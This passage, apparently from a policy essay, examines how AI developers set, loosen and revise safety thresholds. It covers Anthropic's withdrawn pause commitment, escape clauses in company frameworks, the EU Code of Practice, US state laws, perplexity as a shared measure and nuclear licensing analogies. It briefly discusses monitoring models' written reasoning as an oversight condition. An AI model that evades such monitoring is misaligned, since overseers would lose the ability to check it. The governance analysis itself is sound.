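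Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model's risks are contained. Williams and Freund explain that this reverses Anthropic's earlier approach, which started from strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors match the stricter ones or if it has a clear lead.

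The exception for a clear lead makes economic sense, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can prevent harm by holding back. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and it will usually be able to name a competitor that might be close, so the promise will seldom apply. This is partly why the promise is easier to keep.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day as the new policy, Karnofsky (2026) argued that the pause commitment was a bad idea on its merits and said he had never seen a voluntary pause as a main goal.

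He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. As most people understood the old policy, it would then have required the company to protect its models against theft by states. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or limiting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

This prospect put pressure on how Anthropic interpreted its own tests. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he thinks removing the penalty makes it easier for the company to be honest about risk.

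The release example supports Karnofsky's point about incentives, since Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold when no automatic pause was attached. But the company could also have kept the automatic pause and reduced the pressure by letting an outsider read the results. Karnofsky says that outside review is still experimental, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do damage that Anthropic would struggle to counter without revealing secrets. Version 3.0 requires such a review only when a model is highly capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public report.

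Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. More than nine months after applying its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

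He is probably right that a pause on unclear evidence would not persuade governments by itself. But a pause was also originally meant to keep a possibly dangerous model from doing harm, and it can do that whether or not anyone else is convinced. How much harm it prevents depends on how soon a rival releases a similar model.

Karnofsky did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Since then, Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks and OpenAI has halted some of its training. These delays are far shorter than the years he had in mind, so they hardly refute him, but evidently companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily despite competition.

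### What the critics had relied on

Many critics cared more about the promise than about whether a pause was a good idea. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true but was surprised by how few specific promises anyone had cited.

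Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions had an escape clause in case competitors were reckless. A critic quoted an earlier defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger replied that the text had stated clearly when the company would pause, and that whether Anthropic might change the text was a separate question. The critic answered that the condition that really mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea.

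The critic is describing what economists call discretion, which *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) defines as the kind of rule that "provides no guarantees" about future behaviour. Karnofsky objects that Anthropic could not simply revise its policy at any time, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. The effort involved is an obstacle to changing the policy on a whim, but a weaker one when the company's leaders want the change, because they control the process.

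Some critics had never believed the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, as saying that he had always thought it empty. A reader then asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance. In the release example, people like him don't trust the promise because they expect the company to break it. The promise was valuable to Anthropic because other people did trust it.

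Anthropic openly withdrew its pause commitment less than nine months before it declared its AI research threshold met. It had not released a model in breach of the commitment. Karnofsky preferred withdrawing early to waiting until the last moment, which he thought would signal to other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. An early change gives outsiders time to adjust, but it also lets a company earn trust from a commitment for more than two years and then withdraw before having to give anything up to keep it.

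One critic complained that the promise had been impossible from the start, because no company could expect to keep out state-backed hackers. Karnofsky partly agrees. He says that even while promoting these policies, he thought such security was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, but he hoped that companies would agree on the goal and "figure something out". If so, time inconsistency explains only part of what went wrong, since Anthropic had also promised something it did not know how to do.

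### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

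They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that admits a high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. They argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

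In Barro and Gordon's model, reputation alone could not enforce the ideal rule but could enforce a milder one, which gives some support to choosing a weaker promise. Suppose the developer in the release example promises only to restrict a dangerous model to vetted customers. Release is then worth 35 to the developer instead of 50, and the developer's share of the harm falls from 20 to 10. Breaking the promise would raise its net gain only from 25 to 30, so a modest penalty would be enough to make it keep the promise. Whether the public should accept the weaker promise depends on how much of the wider harm the restriction prevents.

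Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more of these less demanding promises without waiting for its competitors. For example, it could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

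## Revising a threshold when the evidence improves

Developers sometimes have good reason to change a promise because it was a mistake. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for any model that passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but does not automatically require them. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level needed the safeguards.

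If Anthropic was right, keeping the old threshold would have meant enforcing a known mistake. But if a company can loosen a threshold whenever it decides the threshold is too strict, the threshold doesn't bind it. A revision procedure has to allow real corrections and block changes that a developer wants only because its model has failed.

### Putting a price on revision

The economist Susanne Lohmann studied this dilemma in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government puts a strict central banker in charge of inflation but can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 15, the government will overrule the banker for a gain of 25, which leaves it 10 ahead, but not for a gain of 10, which would leave it 5 behind. The banker's decisions therefore stand except in a crisis.

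A developer that revises a threshold might have to accept a delay or make a public admission. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model triggered an evaluation before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. It could then write a new test, but it could not resume training until it had updated the policy, which required the board's approval. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

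A fixed cost works in Lohmann's model because the government wants what the public wants, so it gains a lot from overruling the banker only when something has gone badly wrong in the economy. But a developer also gains from releasing its model, so it can gain a lot from revising a threshold without any new evidence. In the earlier release example, the developer gained 30 by breaking its promise, so a cost of 15 would not stop it. A cost of 35 would, but it would also block a well-founded correction worth 25.

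The developer can reduce this problem by tying revisions to evidence that it does not control. In the cyberattack example, it based its 50% trigger on professional testers, who gained control of 65% of the simulated networks. It could commit to raising the trigger only if an outside laboratory repeated the measurement and the professionals gained control of at least 75%. Their results do not depend on whether the developer wants to release a model.

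The developer could still choose when to ask for the measurement. If it asked only after a model had failed, it would find out when its trigger was too strict but never when it was too lax. Setting a fixed date for repeating the measurement would remove most of that choice.

### Wartime suspensions of the gold standard

Countries on the gold standard promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret this promise as a rule with an escape clause. A government could suspend the promise during a war, on the understanding that it would later return to the old price. Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, while at war with France, and resumed them at the pre-war price in 1821. The United States suspended them during the Civil War and resumed them in 1879.

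Everyone could see whether a country was at war, and a government was unlikely to start one just to escape the gold standard. Because lenders expected a return to the old price, they trusted that inflation would not permanently wipe out the value of their loans, so governments could still borrow during the suspension.

But returning to an old number can be a mistake. Britain suspended the gold standard again around the First World War and went back to it in 1925 at the pre-war price, although British costs had risen too far for that price. This made British exports expensive, and Britain left the gold standard in 1931. A developer that suspends a threshold should therefore set a date for restoring it and check before then whether the old number is still right.

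### How clinical trials change course

Medical researchers often have to revise a trial already under way. In a blinded trial, they don't know which patients received the drug, so they can't tell which changes to the analysis would favour it. They can amend the plan before anyone reveals the treatment groups, as long as they date and explain the amendment.

In early 2020, American researchers changed the main outcome of a trial of the drug remdesivir. They had planned to judge the drug by patients' condition on day 15, but switched to time to recovery after learning that COVID-19 could last longer than they had assumed. The statisticians who proposed the change had seen no outcome data. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel et al., 2020) reports that the drug did better than the placebo on both outcomes.

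Researchers can also plan a change in advance. An adaptive trial has rules for responding to certain results, such as dropping a dose that does not work or recruiting more patients if outcomes vary more than expected.

Stopping early requires particular care because each look at the data is another chance of a false positive. If researchers test for an effect at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions and stop at the first significant result, their false-positive rate is about 14%. A stopping boundary divides the permitted error among the looks. The commonly used O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires very strong evidence early on and leaves most of the permitted error for the end.

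The imaginary developer could use such a boundary to clear a model after testing it on 100 of the 200 simulated networks. The table shows how often a model with a true success rate of 50% would wrongly pass.

| Plan | Highest passing score after 100 networks | Highest passing score after 200 | Chance of wrongly passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, at the end | None | 88 | 5.2% |
| Two looks, ordinary strict rule each time | 41 | 88 | 7.7% |
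| Two looks, O'Brien-Fleming boundary | 38 | 88 | 5.6% |

With the boundary, the developer can stop early for a model that is clearly weak, and the risk hardly rises.

In many large trials, an independent monitoring board looks at the results by treatment group while the trial is running. Its members have no financial stake in the drug. They can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming patients or is clearly working. The researchers who might rewrite the analysis do not see these results.

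A developer could copy this by having an outside evaluator withhold the scores until its own engineers have decided which test networks are faulty. The engineers would be less blind than medical researchers, though, because they work with the model every day and have a fair idea of what it can do, and there are no treatment groups to hide from them.

### The escape clauses in company frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written clauses that would let them lower their safeguards because of what someone else is doing.

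| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, version 2 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Who approves | The board, after consulting the company's trust and governments | The board, after consulting the trust | The company's leadership, which the board can overrule |
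| Notice | Publication before the change takes effect | Publication before the change takes effect | None stated |
| What the company must make public | Its case for the change, as far as possible | The overall risk from AI, including its own | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |

Anthropic's 2023 clause applied only if AI could help stop the catastrophe. To avoid a "race to the bottom", the same policy barred Anthropic from counting rivals' language models when judging how much risk its own model added. Williams and Freund describe how version 2 broadened the clause. Anthropic could now act on a forecast about an ordinary competitor and no longer had to consult governments first, though it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

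OpenAI's trigger is better because the company must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has already acted. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. But this lets the least careful developer set the minimum. If a rival's safeguards stopped 60% of attacks, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 99% to 61%.

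The condition about overall risk is also weak when many companies apply it separately. Suppose one reckless release creates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and ten other developers each add about one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each of the ten could call its own contribution small, but together they would roughly double the risk.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser still. It says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it does not seem to name an event that would trigger a change or set a limit on how large the change could be.

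Unlike governments on the gold standard, which were expected to set a date or condition for ending a suspension, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specified when it would restore suspended safeguards. A rival's dangerous model may stay in use for years, so a suspension could easily become permanent.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has less need for such a clause because the company no longer promises to adopt the strictest safeguards on its own. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals already pose, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

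A developer can also fail to revise its rules when it should. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. The Next Web reported a rewrite in August 2026, but OpenAI had not finished it when it rated Astra Critical in September. Outsiders therefore had no chance to criticise a new standard before the company relied on it.

### Four rules for revising a threshold

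A developer could adopt these rules:

- apply a looser threshold only to later models;
- report results under both the old and the new criteria;
- make loosening harder than tightening;
- require approval from someone who has no stake in the release.

**A looser threshold should apply only to later models.** Amending a trial's plan before unblinding works because nobody yet knows whom the change will help. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to apply the change only to models that nobody has tested, even at an early checkpoint. Otherwise, the developer could slightly alter a failed model and call it new. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have applied its May 2025 exemption for some insiders to Opus 4, which it released eight days later.

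One objection is that a developer might have to act on a test it knows is broken. Suppose its model takes control of 96 of the 200 networks, and the staff then notice that 20 networks displayed a password by mistake. The model took control of 18 of those. Without the 20 faulty networks, its score is 78 out of 180, which is just low enough to pass the strict rule.

If the plan already sets out how to remove faulty networks, and people who have not seen the scores apply it, removing these 20 is not a revision. If nobody planned for the fault, the developer can treat the result as inconclusive, apply the stronger safeguards and run a corrected test. A harmless model might then spend some weeks under unnecessary restrictions, which is a real drawback but usually a tolerable one. If the fault had made the model look weaker than it was, the developer should correct the test immediately, because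 this rule delays only loosening.

**Developers who revise a threshold should report results under both the old and the new criteria.** Anthropic revised its AI research threshold on 2 April 2026 and again on 8 July. In July, it specified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only make up for a slowdown that has other causes. In August, it reported that the speedup was below twofold. If Anthropic had also reported its verdict under the April wording, readers would have known whether the July change affected the outcome.

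Marked-up copies help readers follow small edits to a policy but not a complete rewrite. Anthropic lists such copies for several recent revisions but not for version 3.0. Keeping former safety goals in their original wording, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does, is a better practice. One of those goals was for Anthropic to match its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks by January 2027. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had done this, and readers can compare its evidence with the goal it set in February.

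Running both the old and new tests costs more, and a developer could publicise whichever result it prefers. It should therefore say beforehand which test will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. To limit the cost, it can stop using the old test after running both once on the same model, which shows readers roughly how the two scales compare.

Loosening a threshold should be harder than tightening one, because a developer already has commercial reasons to loosen its thresholds and few to tighten them. A developer could tighten a threshold at once but require a month's public notice before loosening one. Anthropic has a mild version of this for its safety goals, saying it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

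Thresholds could become too strict over time if developers correct lax ones more readily than strict ones. Suppose evidence shows that ten thresholds are too lax and ten are too strict. If the developer corrects all ten lax ones but only four of the strict ones, it will keep six thresholds that it knows are too strict. A developer that expects this may also set lax thresholds at the start, since it can always tighten them later. Scheduled reviews would help, especially if they required the same standard of evidence for loosening a threshold as for tightening it.

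It isn't always clear whether a change loosens a threshold, because a new test may be harder in some ways and easier in others. The developer can apply the old and new criteria to the results of its earlier models, and treat the change as loosening if the new criterion would clear any model that the old one stopped.

**Someone with no stake in the release should approve the change.** Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports contain a useful definition of independence. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on working with AI developers. But these reviewers only comment on the reports, while the board approves changes to the policy.

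At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. These powers may influence the group even if the leadership never overrules it. In Lohmann's model, a central banker knows when the government would step in and gives way just enough to prevent it, so the government never has to use its power. The advisory group might likewise approve doubtful changes to avoid a confrontation, and outsiders would see only that the group and the leadership agreed.

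An independent approver who would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a useful release may refuse too often. The developer could require the approver to decide within a month and give written reasons, with the old threshold staying in force until then. A month would be too long in an emergency like the one Anthropic imagined in 2023. For such a case, the developer could let its board suspend a threshold for 30 days, after which the threshold would return unless the approver agreed to extend the suspension.

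## Thresholds fixed by law or by agreement between developers

An outsider can limit a developer's freedom to revise its own threshold by enforcing the threshold the developer wrote or by setting one for it. Enforcement penalizes the developer for breaking its commitment, but it also gives the developer a reason to commit to less. If the outsider sets the threshold, the developer can't protect itself by picking a lax one, but the outsider has to know enough to choose well. If the same threshold also binds the developer's rivals, competition gives the developer less reason to violate it.

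### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it is vague about how, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides the detail. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show compliance with the Act another way.

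A signatory must write a framework that contains:

- measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
- acceptance criteria, which explain how the company will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is safe;
- an outline of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- a forecast of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far;
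- the points during development at which it will run lighter tests.

The criteria must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that attackers get around. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

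The Code lets signatories choose the level of each tier. In the cyberattack example, a signatory could set its trigger at 95% of the simulated networks, but it would have to justify that number to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The Code does require every signatory to define tiers for four risks, including harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped.

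The deadlines only partly prevent a company from fitting its criteria to its results. A signatory must settle its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model covered by these rules, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must notify the Commission once it knows that training will exceed a set amount of computing power, so the framework will often be due before the final tests. But the Code does not repeat these deadlines for updates. For each update, the company must record what it changed, why and when, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the change.

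If the Code had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could still have relaxed its security standard just before releasing Opus 4. The AI Office would have received the new text by 21 May, one day before the release.

The reporting rules are stronger. At least once a year after a release, a signatory must list any departures from its framework and the reasons for them. Its report on each model must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no such statement in any of the three reports they checked. The signatory's report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This report goes to the AI Office, so the public may see much less.

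The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This later deadline applies to Opus 4.

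Enforcement depends on staff who can judge whether a company's tiers make sense. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies.

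### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify models whose abilities could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition fixes how severe the harm must be, but the law doesn't set a maximum probability for that harm or the level of ability that counts as dangerous. A developer that departs from its published framework can be fined $1 million.

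New York came closer to setting a threshold. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

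Illinois' SB 315 is also a transparency bill. Anthropic backed all three, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports, but by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough.

A law that penalises departures from a company's own framework applies only to the framework the company files. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may have good reasons to write a separate legal document, since a policy written for the public can include hopes and plans that no court could enforce. But the company can then loosen its more ambitious public policy without breaking the law.

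### Perplexity as a shared measure

Developers could also agree on a threshold among themselves, but they would need a measure that works for all their models. OpenAI favours perplexity.

To calculate log-perplexity, a developer gives the model text it did not see in training and records the probability, p, that the model assigned to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, so a lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

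In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published scores on the company's internal code. The table converts his scores into the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
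| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Perplexity does not depend on the choice of prompt, harness or grader, any of which can change an evaluation result. Developers can measure it before they add tools and further training. Pachocki also expects it to stay informative after models reach the top of today's benchmarks.

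The main weakness of these scores as a safety threshold is that they don't show which capabilities will appear. At the level in the table's last row, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" but does not know what they will be, and he says nobody could have predicted the earlier ones from the scores either. A limit at 0.70 might therefore be too late for one danger and needlessly early for another.

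Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, so it can miss a lot of progress, as OpenAI's own scores suggest. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi) notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before answering. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

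Some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much, so the lowest possible score is unknown. A developer that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has closed 38% of the remaining gap if that floor is 0.60, but only 23% if it is 0.50. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in ability, so the same drop in perplexity would add more danger there than at higher scores.

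Comparing companies' scores is easier. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, dividing the text into tokens the same way, and reported 0.819. For companies that divide text differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests using bits per byte, which measures prediction error over a fixed amount of text. The two models in the earlier example had perplexities of 8 and 5.3 on the same passage, but both used 3,000 bits in total. If the passage is 4,000 bytes long, both score 0.75 bits per byte.

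The companies would still have to agree on which text to use for measuring perplexity, since a model trained mostly on code will do well on code. Shared test passages could also leak into training data. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

These weaknesses make perplexity a poor basis for approving a model. It is better suited to deciding when a developer must stop and run fuller tests, because a false alarm then adds some testing time, and the developer keeps evaluating the model even after a low-risk score.

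### What OpenAI asked for on 30 November

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It also wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. OpenAI wants common standards because it now makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies are doing the same.

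At the first threshold, OpenAI would ask whether people can still monitor the models, since this has become harder as models have grown more capable. Pachocki says one thing that might satisfy this condition is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

The proposal has no number for the first limit, and PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no date either. OpenAI did not explain how good monitoring would have to be. InfoCom reports that the company also did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connects the idea to the White House accord of September 2026, in which the companies agreed to establish safety standards. That accord is voluntary, so a developer that agreed to a limit could still withdraw after a test result exceeded it.

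### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026) set out "an early outline" of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a few hours before OpenAI's post. He wants companies to assess risks before training a frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government bodies or approved third parties would test models and audit companies, which would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

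Under another principle, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), models that reach certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and an authority could block the training or release of a model that did not. This would take the final decision away from the developer. As Mynavi News reports it, the principle does not specify the levels, the standards or the authority.

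Amodei also proposes that a company wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, a period the authority could extend. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A waiting period is easy to define exactly, unlike a capability threshold, but it guarantees only a delay, whatever the tests find.

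Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collects several objections. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI liked many of the ideas but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill it had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock said a fair test of Anthropic's commitment would be for someone to write the strong bill the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

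Mowshowitz agrees with much of the plan but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Developers have the best claim to decide what a test result means, because they know how they trained the model and where their tests are weak, but they can share much of that knowledge. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies tell governments, before a large training run, how capable they expect the model to be and whether it will approach a risk threshold. Companies would also say who will evaluate the model and how long the evaluators will have. Governments could later compare the forecast with the results. Belfield argues that this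 would place little burden on companies, since they already hold the information, and that companies could share commercially sensitive parts only with governments.

Knowing a model well does not qualify a company to decide how many deaths other people should risk. The developer receives much of the benefit from releasing the model, but the public would bear most of the harm if someone used it in an attack. OpenAI itself says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

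Some people who accept this still don't want the government to set thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would require developers to disclose how they test for and reduce risk, but would leave the technology unregulated. Courts would award compensation for actual harm, and states would hold off on several kinds of AI law for three years. This approach avoids writing a bad threshold into law while the science is young, and courts can judge an accident with more evidence than a regulator has beforehand.

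The argument is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion stands to lose only $1 billion on average, so liability would make it consider only a tenth of the harm. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would still hold a company liable for failing to take reasonable care even if it had complied with the rules.

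Regulators may also be too slow. Amodei made a similar point about the political system in June. The experts who led the EU drafting suggested reviewing their chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At the average pace of its past revisions, Anthropic would change its policy about five times between reviews. A legislature could fix the acceptable level of risk, which should change slowly, and let a technical agency update the indicators.

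A regulator could come to depend on the companies it regulates. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, think judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Giving the regulator's approval no weight in court would reduce that danger, as would paying enough to hire experts who might otherwise work for the companies.

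A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, rather than judge the most powerful models one at a time. It would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Someone would still have to decide which test shows that a model has surpassed people, and how to run it, since Astra's score on the same puzzle games changed with the harness.

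## Acceptance criteria in nuclear licensing and aircraft certification

The AI laws described above mostly let developers choose their own thresholds. American regulators of nuclear reactors and airliners have set the criteria themselves for more than fifty years, usually long before a company builds the reactor or aircraft. Some of these criteria have stayed in place through decades of new research. The Boeing 737 MAX met its criteria, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

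### The limits for emergency core cooling

The fuel in most power reactors consists of uranium pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, with water flowing around them. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency cooling system has to get water back to the fuel quickly. Hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam. The reaction gives off hydrogen and more heat, and it makes the metal brittle. The cold water coming back in could then shatter the tubes and let the fuel spill out.

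The system has to meet five criteria, which appear in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations:

- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C);
- oxidation affects no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the reaction produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
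- the core keeps a shape that water can still cool;
- the system goes on removing heat for as long as the fuel produces it.

An operator cannot test a pipe break in a working plant, so the limits apply to calculated results. The operator simulates breaks of different sizes and in different places, up to a clean break of the largest pipe, and the worst case must stay within the limits.

These limits were set after a long public dispute. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which at the time both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim criteria in 1971 with a limit of 2,300°F. Critics challenged them, and the commission held a hearing that began in January 1972 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Opponents could cross-examine the government's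 witnesses, and some of the government's own researchers testified that the criteria were too weak. The commission then lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and added the 17% limit. It relied partly on experiments in which researchers squeezed rings of oxidised cladding until they cracked.

In a filing from the hearing, the commission's staff said they expected research to keep producing new information and would review it as it arrived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, keeps the filing in its records.

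### Better calculations under the same limits

When the rule came out in January 1974, nobody could accurately predict how a core would behave in such an accident, so the commission required pessimistic assumptions. For example, operators had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power and that the fuel's decay heat was 20% higher than the standard estimate.

By the late 1980s, experiments had shown that the real temperatures would be much lower than these calculations predicted, as the NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988). It let operators use a realistic calculation instead, provided they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough. The limits of 2,200°F and 17% did not change, as the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in its review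 of the final version (ACRS 1988).

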